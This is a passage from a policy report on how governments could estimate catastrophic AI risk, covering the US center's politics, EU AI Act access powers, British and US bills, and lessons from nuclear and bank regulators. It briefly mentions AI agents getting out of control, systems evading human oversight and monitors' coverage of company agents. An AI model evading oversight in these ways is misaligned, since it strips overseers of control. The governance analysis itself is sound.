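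The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about it (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether the government estimates the likelihood of harm or only checks a model against a list of abilities.

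### The move towards the White House

Trump signed the "super intelligence" order in September to reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunity", according to GovCIO's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The center became CAISSI, but the new name probably matters less than the changes in who directs AI policy.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. Its work includes carrying out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders form their own body to set safety and security standards. Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing",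 ABC News reported, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. If developers write the standards and nobody else tests them, the developers' own judgements about acceptable risk could become national policy.

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither describes the White House changing a finding.

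White House involvement may have begun much earlier. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months before October. If so, Cairncross had already been invited to help run the center when he helped order the pause in its reports.

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report could come closer to an overall judgement of risk than anything the center has published, and the center's staff might contribute to it. But the council consists of presidential advisers, including Sacks, who joined earlier in 2026 and has been a leading advocate of light regulation within the administration.

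### Resources, publication and political distance

Money, freedom to publish and independence from politicians affect a risk estimate differently, and restoring one would not restore the others. With $84 million from Congress, the center could hire risk modellers and run longer tests, but Cairncross could still withhold the results from the public. If the White House lifted the pause, the center could publish more of its findings but would still have a staff of only about 30.

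The British experience partly supports those who want the center closer to the White House. AISI has moved into the department that serves the prime minister, and Burnham read its warning aloud to a parliamentary committee. In Washington in June, the people who decided what would happen to Fable 5 were close to the president, but the center's director, Fall, was not. If he had worked alongside them, he would have had a better chance to explain whether rival models had the same weakness.

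Some people quoted by ABC News also argue that a place near the president could bring the center more money, but its allocation was still $10 million in November.

Staff who depend on the White House may soften an unwelcome finding before anyone asks them to. Critics told ABC News that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. AISI's staff could face the same pressure from British ministers, but AISI still publishes results that a minister or developer may dislike, so outsiders have some evidence of how it behaves. They have much less evidence about the US center, so losing political distance is more harmful when the center can't publish.

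Some findings, such as how to get past a model's safeguards or how the model broke into a particular kind of software, should stay secret because they could help criminals. Secrecy can also improve an estimate, because analysts can use intelligence about foreign attackers and developers may share more about their own weaknesses. The NSA or another agency may already have a good classified estimate, but independent experts could not correct any mistakes in it.

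These reasons apply mostly to the details of tests. Britain's National Risk Register already publishes ratings of attacks on infrastructure without explaining how to carry them out. The US center could do the same for AI. For example, it could state that a cyberattack causing more than $10 billion of damage has a 1 to 5 percent chance of happening in the next year (an invented range) and list its main assumptions. It could keep the exploits and the names of vulnerable systems classified.

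## Legal powers to compel access in the EU, Britain and the United States

Of the three, only the European Union has a law that lets officials demand access to a frontier model to test it. In autumn 2026 Britain was still debating a power that might apply to some developers, and no American bill that would compel access had come close to becoming law. Access alone doesn't produce an estimate, and none of the main laws and proposals appears to require a government body to publish its own figure for the likelihood of a catastrophe.

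### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the European Commission responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

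Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. It must state a purpose and a deadline in each request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The second ground matters more for a risk estimate, because officials don't have to suspect a breach. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by formally warning the Office about a model. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

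For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. Source code shows how a developer built and trained a model, but most of what the model can do depends on its weights. To look inside a model or train it further, the Office would have to argue that the weights count as appropriate technical means, and a developer worried about theft would probably resist.

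Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access or for supplying misleading information. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

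Under the Act's timetable, all four articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. It is unclear how much the Office has used its new powers. The Act doesn't require it to announce a request for documents, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that it had made none. The powers have also applied for only four months, a short time for a formal case, since the Office must consult the member states before an evaluation and will often talk to the developer first.

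The powers have a gap for models used only inside a company, where developers see some of the greatest danger. According to the Act's recitals, the rules for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may therefore fall outside the rules. EU regulators could then examine everything Anthropic sells in Europe without learning how many agents the company runs internally or what they can access.

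### What developers send to Brussels

The EU's code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

These developers also agree to send the Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it must usually include work by independent outside evaluators. The shortest deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days, which applies when critical infrastructure is badly disrupted. The public receives at most summaries of this material.

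The Office therefore receives a regular supply of developers' own risk estimates, which no other government body can count on. Reviewing them is the least independent kind of assessment, and because the code accepts verbal ratings, some estimates may be little more informative than Anthropic's "low". But an official who finds a rating too vague can use Article 91 to ask for the reasoning and Article 92 to test it.

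Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but must show that it complies in its own way, which makes its estimates harder to compare with other developers'.

The Office's weak point is probably staff. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125, including lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. Far fewer can get a model to perform at its best. To buy some of the missing expertise, the Commission invited bids that year for about €9 million of technical assistance, including risk-modelling workshops and evaluation tools for the main systemic risks. The purpose is right, since risk modelling is where AISI's capacity is least visible, but AISI spends more than €9 million every two months.

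### The British law that never came

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill the government was drafting to address frontier AI's dangers to public safety while supporting growth. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said Labour would work to make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI. The plan lapsed under Keir Starmer.

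Ministers then fell back on the position that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. The minister gave this answer in July 2025 when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers (Clark 2025, in *AI Security Institute*). Kanishka Narayan repeated it in April 2026 when asked about independent safety assessments, and described AISI's role as building an evidence base (Parallel Parliament). This approach works for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because the bank already has a regulator. But it doesn't cover models that developers haven't released, or criminals, who have no regulator.

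On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI already had early access to recent models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first.

Even that didn't immediately persuade him. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he said at Labour's autumn conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the infrastructure to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer Breese quoted thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is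 different from a ban on training. The argument is also irrelevant to access, since the models that AISI struggled to obtain in September came from American companies.

By 12 October the minister's tone had changed. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. Britain now has roughly the opposite problem with AI, because it has more than a hundred technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

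### The clause in the cyber security bill

The British government chose to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and deals with essential services and their digital suppliers. In early September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers had been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The Cabinet Office then promised, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to look at how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at the risk that AI systems evade human oversight.

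Accounts of the amendment ministers tabled on 19 October differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much larger power, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

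The larger power would depend on who uses a model. If an energy company or data centre relies on one, the model and its developer could both count as a "critical supplier". Ministers would settle much of the detail later in secondary legislation, so both accounts of the clause may be fair.

The clause would be most useful to a risk estimate as a source of incident data. Reports of near misses would help AISI estimate how often agents get out of control in ordinary use, which AISI said after its own incident in July that it could not do. The power to test looks less useful. If it depends on an essential service using the model, officials would usually get access only after release, and they would have had no right to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The clause also would not cover a model that criminals use but no British hospital or utility does.

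Smith objects to the procedure as well as the power. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The complaint is reasonable, because the clause could give Britain its first general power over AI developers.

Smith also warns that regulation could delay Britain's access to models it needs for cyber defence. Smith cites GovAI's finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. These figures support the warning only weakly. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 percent. The AI Act may account for some of the extra four percentage points in the EU, but so may other European rules. Still, a developer that dislikes a British inspection can launch elsewhere first, and AISI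 might then wait longer for the model than it does now.

### *Guardrails for growth*

Two weeks after the date Smith gave for that debate, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed a report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. It was published on 18 November. The committee had opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

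The committee identifies ten gaps. Several of them correspond closely to information that AISI lacks for an estimate.

| Gap identified by the committee | What closing it could give an estimator |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | A list of the harms to estimate, and how precise each estimate has to be |
| No statutory power of access to models | Test results for every major model, before its release |
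| No independent verification of safety claims | Confirmation of facts that only the company holds, such as how much its monitors cover |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | A reason to find out how many agents a company runs and with what permissions |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Counts of accidents and near misses, from which to estimate how often they happen |

The gap on acceptable risk is the most fundamental. If Parliament decided that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people (an invented threshold), somebody would have to estimate that chance for each model. A finding that the model "could" help an attacker would no longer be enough. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, answering to Parliament and taking advice from research institutions.

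The committee calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". AISI and Anthropic came close to such a disagreement two weeks later, when AISI's tests weakened part of the case for Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2. British law does not specify what should happen next, or even require AISI to say whether it disagrees with the rating.

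The committee also wants a power to halt deployment and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. But it admits that most developers of the strongest models are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. It is therefore collecting evidence on a global safety convention, which Britain could promote when it leads the G20 in 2027.

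Burnham took up some of these ideas on 30 November, and suggested that the independent experts who check on developers might work inside the companies. Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An expert inside a company would see what it redacts, but officials will be no better informed if the company can still decide what the expert tells them.

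A more sweeping bill before Parliament, by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban the development of AI that can seriously damage national security by overriding human authorities. It would also provide for monitoring of earlier steps towards such AI and for possible prison sentences. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that private members' bills like this very rarely become law. Somebody would need to judge which systems have the banned ability, so the ban would increase demand for government testing.

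### Bills in the US Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the American bill that had made the most progress by the summer, would give the US center money and a legal basis, but no power over developers. The House science committee voted for it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the center's 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

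At the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for each technical employee, $20 million would pay for at most 57 people. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, enough for about 285 people, but withdrew it. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget, because it could stop the center from hiring the experts it needs to make an estimate even if it had the money.

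The bill would at least make the center harder to abolish or sideline, and it calls for a study of whether the center needs more authority or should move elsewhere in government. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered putting it in the departments of Energy, War or State. One reason to move it is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. AISI has a similar problem in the Cabinet Office.

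The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice.

This would compel access for a private auditor, not for the government. Whether officials could use it for their own estimate would depend on what auditors had to pass on. The center has some influence here because it could refuse to license an auditor that accepts poor access or never asks about likelihood.

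The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). State laws already provide some of the information an estimator needs. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which the EU's rules may not cover. Depending on how Congress worded the override, California could lose those summaries even as the federal government gained auditors. Transformer wrote that most Democrats found the override too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

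The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest of the American proposals to requiring a risk estimate. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they take part. Officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

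The programme would have to collect data on how likely a given system is to cause incidents such as a loss of control. It would report its findings to the developer and help Congress judge whether such systems could escape human oversight. But the public might never see a figure, because classified tests are a prominent part of the plan. The Department of Energy is a plausible place for the work because it has specialists in weapons of mass destruction and, as Transformer notes, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

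Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check many facts that now rest on the company's word, and the wait would give them time to do so.

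David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that an established company would use regulation to its own advantage. This is a fair worry about any rule a market leader proposes, particularly one that is expensive for smaller rivals to follow. It is a less convincing objection to access, because evaluators inside Anthropic would burden Anthropic itself. A better way to guard against capture would be to let the government choose the evaluators and decide what they publish.

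The table compares what the proposals would do for a government that wanted its own estimate.

| Law or proposal | Would it compel access? | Would it fund staff? | Would it require a published risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Only through the Commission's general budget | No; developers send theirs to the AI Office and publish summaries at most |
| British cyber bill clause | Perhaps, for suppliers of essential services | No sum announced | Apparently not |
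| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | $20 million a year | No |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Yes, for licensed private auditors | $100 million | Apparently not |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, including weights | No dedicated sum | No, but officials would collect data on likelihood |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes | Not specified | Mandatory risk assessments, but not necessarily by the government |

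Pressure for a binding law grew during the autumn. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked for mandatory government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee outlined six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A House caucus on AI safety started in November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans, but the White House remained firmly opposed to regulating AI, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

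### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

If Britain passes a law, it will have to decide who enforces it. ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with authority over frontier models. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in September for a new oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates the whole.

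AISI does not appear to want a regulator's role. On 12 October, when it published its first views on where technical standards need to improve, it said that it did not seek to mandate requirements. This is consistent with *Guardrails for growth*, which also stresses that AISI is not a regulator. The MPs want to protect the voluntary cooperation and the talent its work depends on.

The main argument for voluntary access is that engineers are more candid with AISI when access is voluntary. This is also a reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator. Even then, engineers could become less candid if AISI had to give the regulator everything it learned. The law would need to state which findings AISI must pass on, such as a serious and uncorrected danger, and which it may keep confidential.

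The other main reason is that the power to approve or ban models can bias a body's risk estimates. A body that has approved a model has a motive to play down dangers it discovers later, and a body that wants to ban one has a motive to exaggerate them. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 soon after its own agencies had reportedly approved it, an honest account of the risk would have embarrassed the department whichever decision was right. An institute that only estimates risk has less reason to distort its findings, because it has no approvals or bans to defend.

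Separation also has drawbacks. Very few people can test a frontier model well, and a regulator without any of them would have to accept AISI's findings or the developer's. Splitting a hundred experts between two bodies might leave both too weak. Officials can also ignore a tester that has no powers, as they seem to have done with the US center.

The EU's AI Office can investigate a model, demand changes and recommend a fine. Combining these roles avoids delays between agencies but creates a conflict of interest. Article 92 reduces this conflict by letting the Commission bring in independent experts. However, the Commission makes the final decision and also promotes European AI.

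The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that developers could no longer pick a lenient one. Developers would pay for this through an opt-in fee. The federation prefers private testers partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and the White House's treatment of the US center does not ease that concern. But a developer could presumably avoid the scheme by not opting in, and a private auditor's estimate would not be the government's own.

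For Britain, the most promising arrangement is probably a small regulator that can demand a model from a company and send it to AISI for testing. The regulator could fine the company or halt a release, and ministers would set the level of acceptable risk. AISI would keep its testers together and could continue working informally with companies that offer more than the law requires.

AISI would also need a duty to state how likely a catastrophe is, because a right of access alone would mostly give it more capability results. Parliament could impose that duty before it settles the argument about regulators, since AISI can publish a range and explain how uncertain it is without any power over developers.

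## How nuclear and bank regulators make their own estimates

AI institutes have never had a duty to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but two American regulators already do much of the work that duty would involve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own risk model of each operating reactor. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, calculates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Both rely heavily on data that the companies they regulate must supply, but they do the calculations themselves.

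### A risk model for each reactor

Reactor operators write probabilistic risk assessments of their own plants, and the NRC encourages them to use these in safety decisions. The NRC checks the operators' work with independent Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which Idaho National Laboratory builds for it.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each defence works or fails. This is one path through such a tree, with invented figures:

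| Step | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | Once in 25 years |
| Both emergency diesel generators fail | 1 in 250 |
| The steam-powered cooling pump fails | 1 in 10 |
| Staff don't restore power in time | 1 in 2 |

Multiplying the four figures gives a 1 in 125,000 chance per year that this path ends in damage to the reactor core. A full model adds up the results for many such paths. SaferAI's ransomware models multiply the figures for the stages of an attack in the same way.

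A fault tree traces a single step back to its causes. Suppose each generator fails to start 1 time in 20. Both would then fail by coincidence 1 time in 400, or 0.25 percent of the time. But bad fuel could stop both at once, and if shared causes like this add 0.15 percentage points, the total is 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250. An analyst who forgot the shared causes would put the yearly chance of core damage at 1 in 200,000, which is more than a third too low.

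The model uses the operator's information mainly to describe the plant. Under its quality plan, the NRC tries to keep each model true to the plant "as-built, as-operated" as far as practical, so analysts need to know what equipment the plant has and how staff run it. Unlike an operator's own model, SPAR models use failure rates based on data from across the industry. A single plant may have had only a handful of generator failures, too few for a reliable rate, and its operator has a motive to explain them away. Federal rules require operators to report serious failures, and the NRC has inspectors stationed at the plants.

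Human mistakes are harder to count than broken generators. NRC analysts estimate how likely they are using SPAR-H, which the NRC and the Idaho laboratory developed in 1994 and revised in 1999 after trying it in the field. The method starts with a basic error rate and adjusts that rate for conditions such as stress and the time available. This part of the estimate still involves a good deal of judgement after decades of practice.

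The laboratory may not be a neutral choice. It belongs to the Department of Energy and is the country's main centre for nuclear energy research, so the people who model reactor accidents work for an organisation that exists partly to develop reactors. AISI's reliance on former staff of AI companies raises the same concern.

### How the NRC uses the models

When inspectors find a fault, the NRC rates it by how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. The rating is green for an increase below 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000 and red above that. Anything worse than green usually brings extra inspections.

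Suppose inspectors discover that one of the two generators in the example could not have started at any time in the past year. The plant was relying on the other generator, which fails 1 time in 20, so the chance of core damage was about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 125,000. The increase is 92 in a million, which is yellow. If the generator had been broken for only a month, the increase would be about 8 in a million, which is white.

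Operators can dispute a rating with their own calculations. In March 2013, a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell during maintenance at Arkansas Nuclear One, killing a worker and cutting off grid power to one of the two reactors. The NRC gave that reactor a preliminary rating of red. Evidence from the operator, Entergy, persuaded the NRC to lower its estimate, and the agency issued a final rating of yellow in 2014. AISI and Anthropic have no comparable procedure for settling a disagreement about Mythos 5.2.

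The NRC also studies near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. According to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, today's models grew out of simplified event trees that analysts used for this work in the early 1980s. If a plant loses grid power and its generators start normally, no harm results, but an analyst can still calculate how likely the power loss was to lead to core damage. With the figures above, the chance was 1 in 5,000. AISI could similarly estimate how likely its July incident was to cause serious harm.

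*The NRC's SPAR Models* lists further uses, including deciding how to investigate incidents and whether to approve changes to a plant's licence. Staff who use a model this often have more chances to notice its mistakes than they would with a model built for a single report.

### Resources and recent changes at the NRC

In recent years the NRC's budget has been more than $900 million a year, roughly ten times AISI's. Most of this pays for licensing and inspection, so the total is a poor guide to what the risk models cost. But those models would be much less useful without the inspectors who find faults and check how plants really run.

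A large budget doesn't protect a regulator from politics. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on reactor licences faster. When the agency's funding lapsed later that year, it stopped normal operations, according to a notice on its page for *From Data to Decisions*, an event about the SPAR models. It continued critical safety work and essential work under the order.

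Risk estimates may become more important under Part 53, the newer reactor rules. In conference slides, Idaho National Laboratory calls risk an "afterthought" in the older rules and says the new ones are "built around" it. But new types of reactor have little operating history, so the NRC's analysts will face a milder version of the problem that AI institutes have.

### The Fed's stress test

Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and calculates whether large banks would have enough capital left to keep lending. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The Fed measures it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted for risk.

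In the 2026 test scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell 30 percent, commercial property prices fell 39 percent and share prices fell 58 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the 32 banks together would lose almost $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent, still far above the 4.5 percent minimum.

The losses depend heavily on the types of loans each bank makes. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) puts losses at 17.1 percent of credit card loans but only 1.5 percent of ordinary domestic mortgages. Synchrony, which lends mostly through credit cards, would lose 20.7 percent of its loans, while Charles Schwab would lose 0.7 percent.

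The Fed estimates how much harm one recession scenario would cause, but not how likely that recession is. The NRC's routine figures give the likelihood of core damage without estimating how many people it would hurt. An estimate of AI catastrophe risk would need both likelihood and size. Neither agency routinely produces both, though nuclear analysts have methods for extending their models to radiation releases and health effects.

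The choice of scenario also limits what the test can reveal. Interest rates fell in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, so neither test measured what a sharp rise would do. Rising rates caused the losses that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

Since 2020, the test results have normally set a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5 percent for each bank, on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. As a rough example, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets whose capital ratio fell by 3.5 points in the test would need a buffer of about $3.5 billion, $1 billion more than the smallest allowed. Eight American banks that regulators classify as important to the global financial system face a further surcharge. After the 2025 test, total requirements ranged from 7 to 16 percent, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Announces Individual Capital Requirements for Large Banks*.

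### How the Fed gets and checks the data

Banks with at least $100 billion in assets have to file detailed reports every month, quarter and year. The monthly reports include data on individual mortgages and credit card accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports* estimates that 35 firms spend 761,839 hours a year on these reports, at a cost of about $55 million. That is roughly 11 full-time staff and $1.6 million per firm. Collecting and processing the reports costs the Fed only about $3 million, though this doesn't include the cost of the people who build the models.

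Data that regulators require can still be wrong. The Federal Reserve (2015) found material inaccuracies in banks' reports and proposed that the largest banks formally vouch for their figures. Those banks' chief financial officers now have to sign the reports, and the Federal Reserve's *Text for FR Y-14A/Q/M General Reporting Instructions* warns that a knowing misstatement counts as fraud and can bring legal sanctions.

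The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* includes several rules that prevent a bank from steering the result:

- The Fed builds its own models and avoids using banks' estimates wherever it can.
- If a bank's data are missing or badly wrong, the Fed assumes a cautious value, such as a loss rate worse than 90 percent of those it sees elsewhere.
- It does not accept extra data from one bank unless it can collect comparable data from every bank with a large exposure of the same kind. Otherwise, banks would volunteer only the data that made them look safer.
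- A separate group of Fed staff checks the models and does not report to the people who build them. A council of outside academics also reviews some of the models.

The Fed's estimates aren't fully independent of the banks. To project trading losses, the Fed uses figures from the banks' own internal models, which it monitors through examinations and comparisons. When it adopted the policy statement in 2019, several commenters wanted it to rely more on banks' models in general, but it kept its own.

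### The banks' complaint about secret models

Banks have long objected that they can't see how the Fed reaches its figures. Covas (2024), testifying to Congress for the Bank Policy Institute, pointed out that the models and scenarios significantly affect capital requirements. In December 2024 the institute, the American Bankers Association and other groups sued the Fed. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed with them. She criticised the stress tests' "limited transparency" and "unreasonable year-over-year volatility", and said there was no meaningful way to appeal, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

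Some evidence supports the complaint about volatility, so a regulator's own model can be unreliable even when it is independent. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points. The Federal Reserve (2025) calculated that averaging this result with the previous year's would give 2.3 points, which implies a fall of 2.8 points in 2024. It admitted that the smaller decline in 2025 partly reflected "unintended volatility in the models", so the banks had not become as much safer as the results suggested.

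Some secrecy is justified because a bank that knows exactly how the Fed calculates losses can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. Fed officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that they try to balance transparency against the risk of making the test less effective. The US center keeps some of its AI tests private for a similar reason.

The Fed has moved a long way towards the banks' position. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) opened its models to public comment. In February 2026 it froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could use the comments before setting new ones. As a result, the 2026 test results did not change any bank's capital requirement. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had earlier led bank supervision, dissented. Barr (2026) argued that public comment on the models would make the tests "stagnate", and that the freeze showed this was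 already happening.

The Fed's board adopted the final rules by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Barr again voted against the changes, warning that they would weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

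Appeals will gradually make regulators' estimates too optimistic if regulators correct only the errors that companies complain about, since no bank has a reason to ask for a higher requirement. After the 2025 stress test, the Fed lowered Morgan Stanley's capital buffer on appeal. Barr supported the decision but said he hoped the Fed would also adjust requirements that were too low, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*. A government that let AI developers challenge its risk figures would need someone to argue for higher ones.

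The Fed also has fewer people for this work. In October 2025 Bowman announced a plan to cut its supervision and regulation division from 500 staff to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. The actual loss may be smaller, because Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) describes the 500 as authorised posts, which may not all be filled. Both figures include staff who do supervisory work other than stress testing. Even at 350, the division would be several times as large as AISI's technical staff.

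### What AI institutes could copy

Both regulators show that a government can make its own estimate from companies' data if the companies must report it and somebody checks it. AISI could collect most of the facts it would need from Anthropic on a form filed regularly. Anthropic could report how many agents run inside the company, what they can access, how much of their activity the monitors cover, and how often customers get past the safeguards. Every developer would answer the same questions, using the same definitions, and have a senior officer sign the form.

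The EU's power to demand documents is the closest equivalent in AI law, but a form that developers filed regularly would be more useful for estimates than occasional requests. It would produce comparable figures over time, and a request for data would no longer suggest that officials suspected a problem. The cost would be small for companies of this size. Even a developer that spent ten times as much on reporting as the average bank would pay about $16 million a year.

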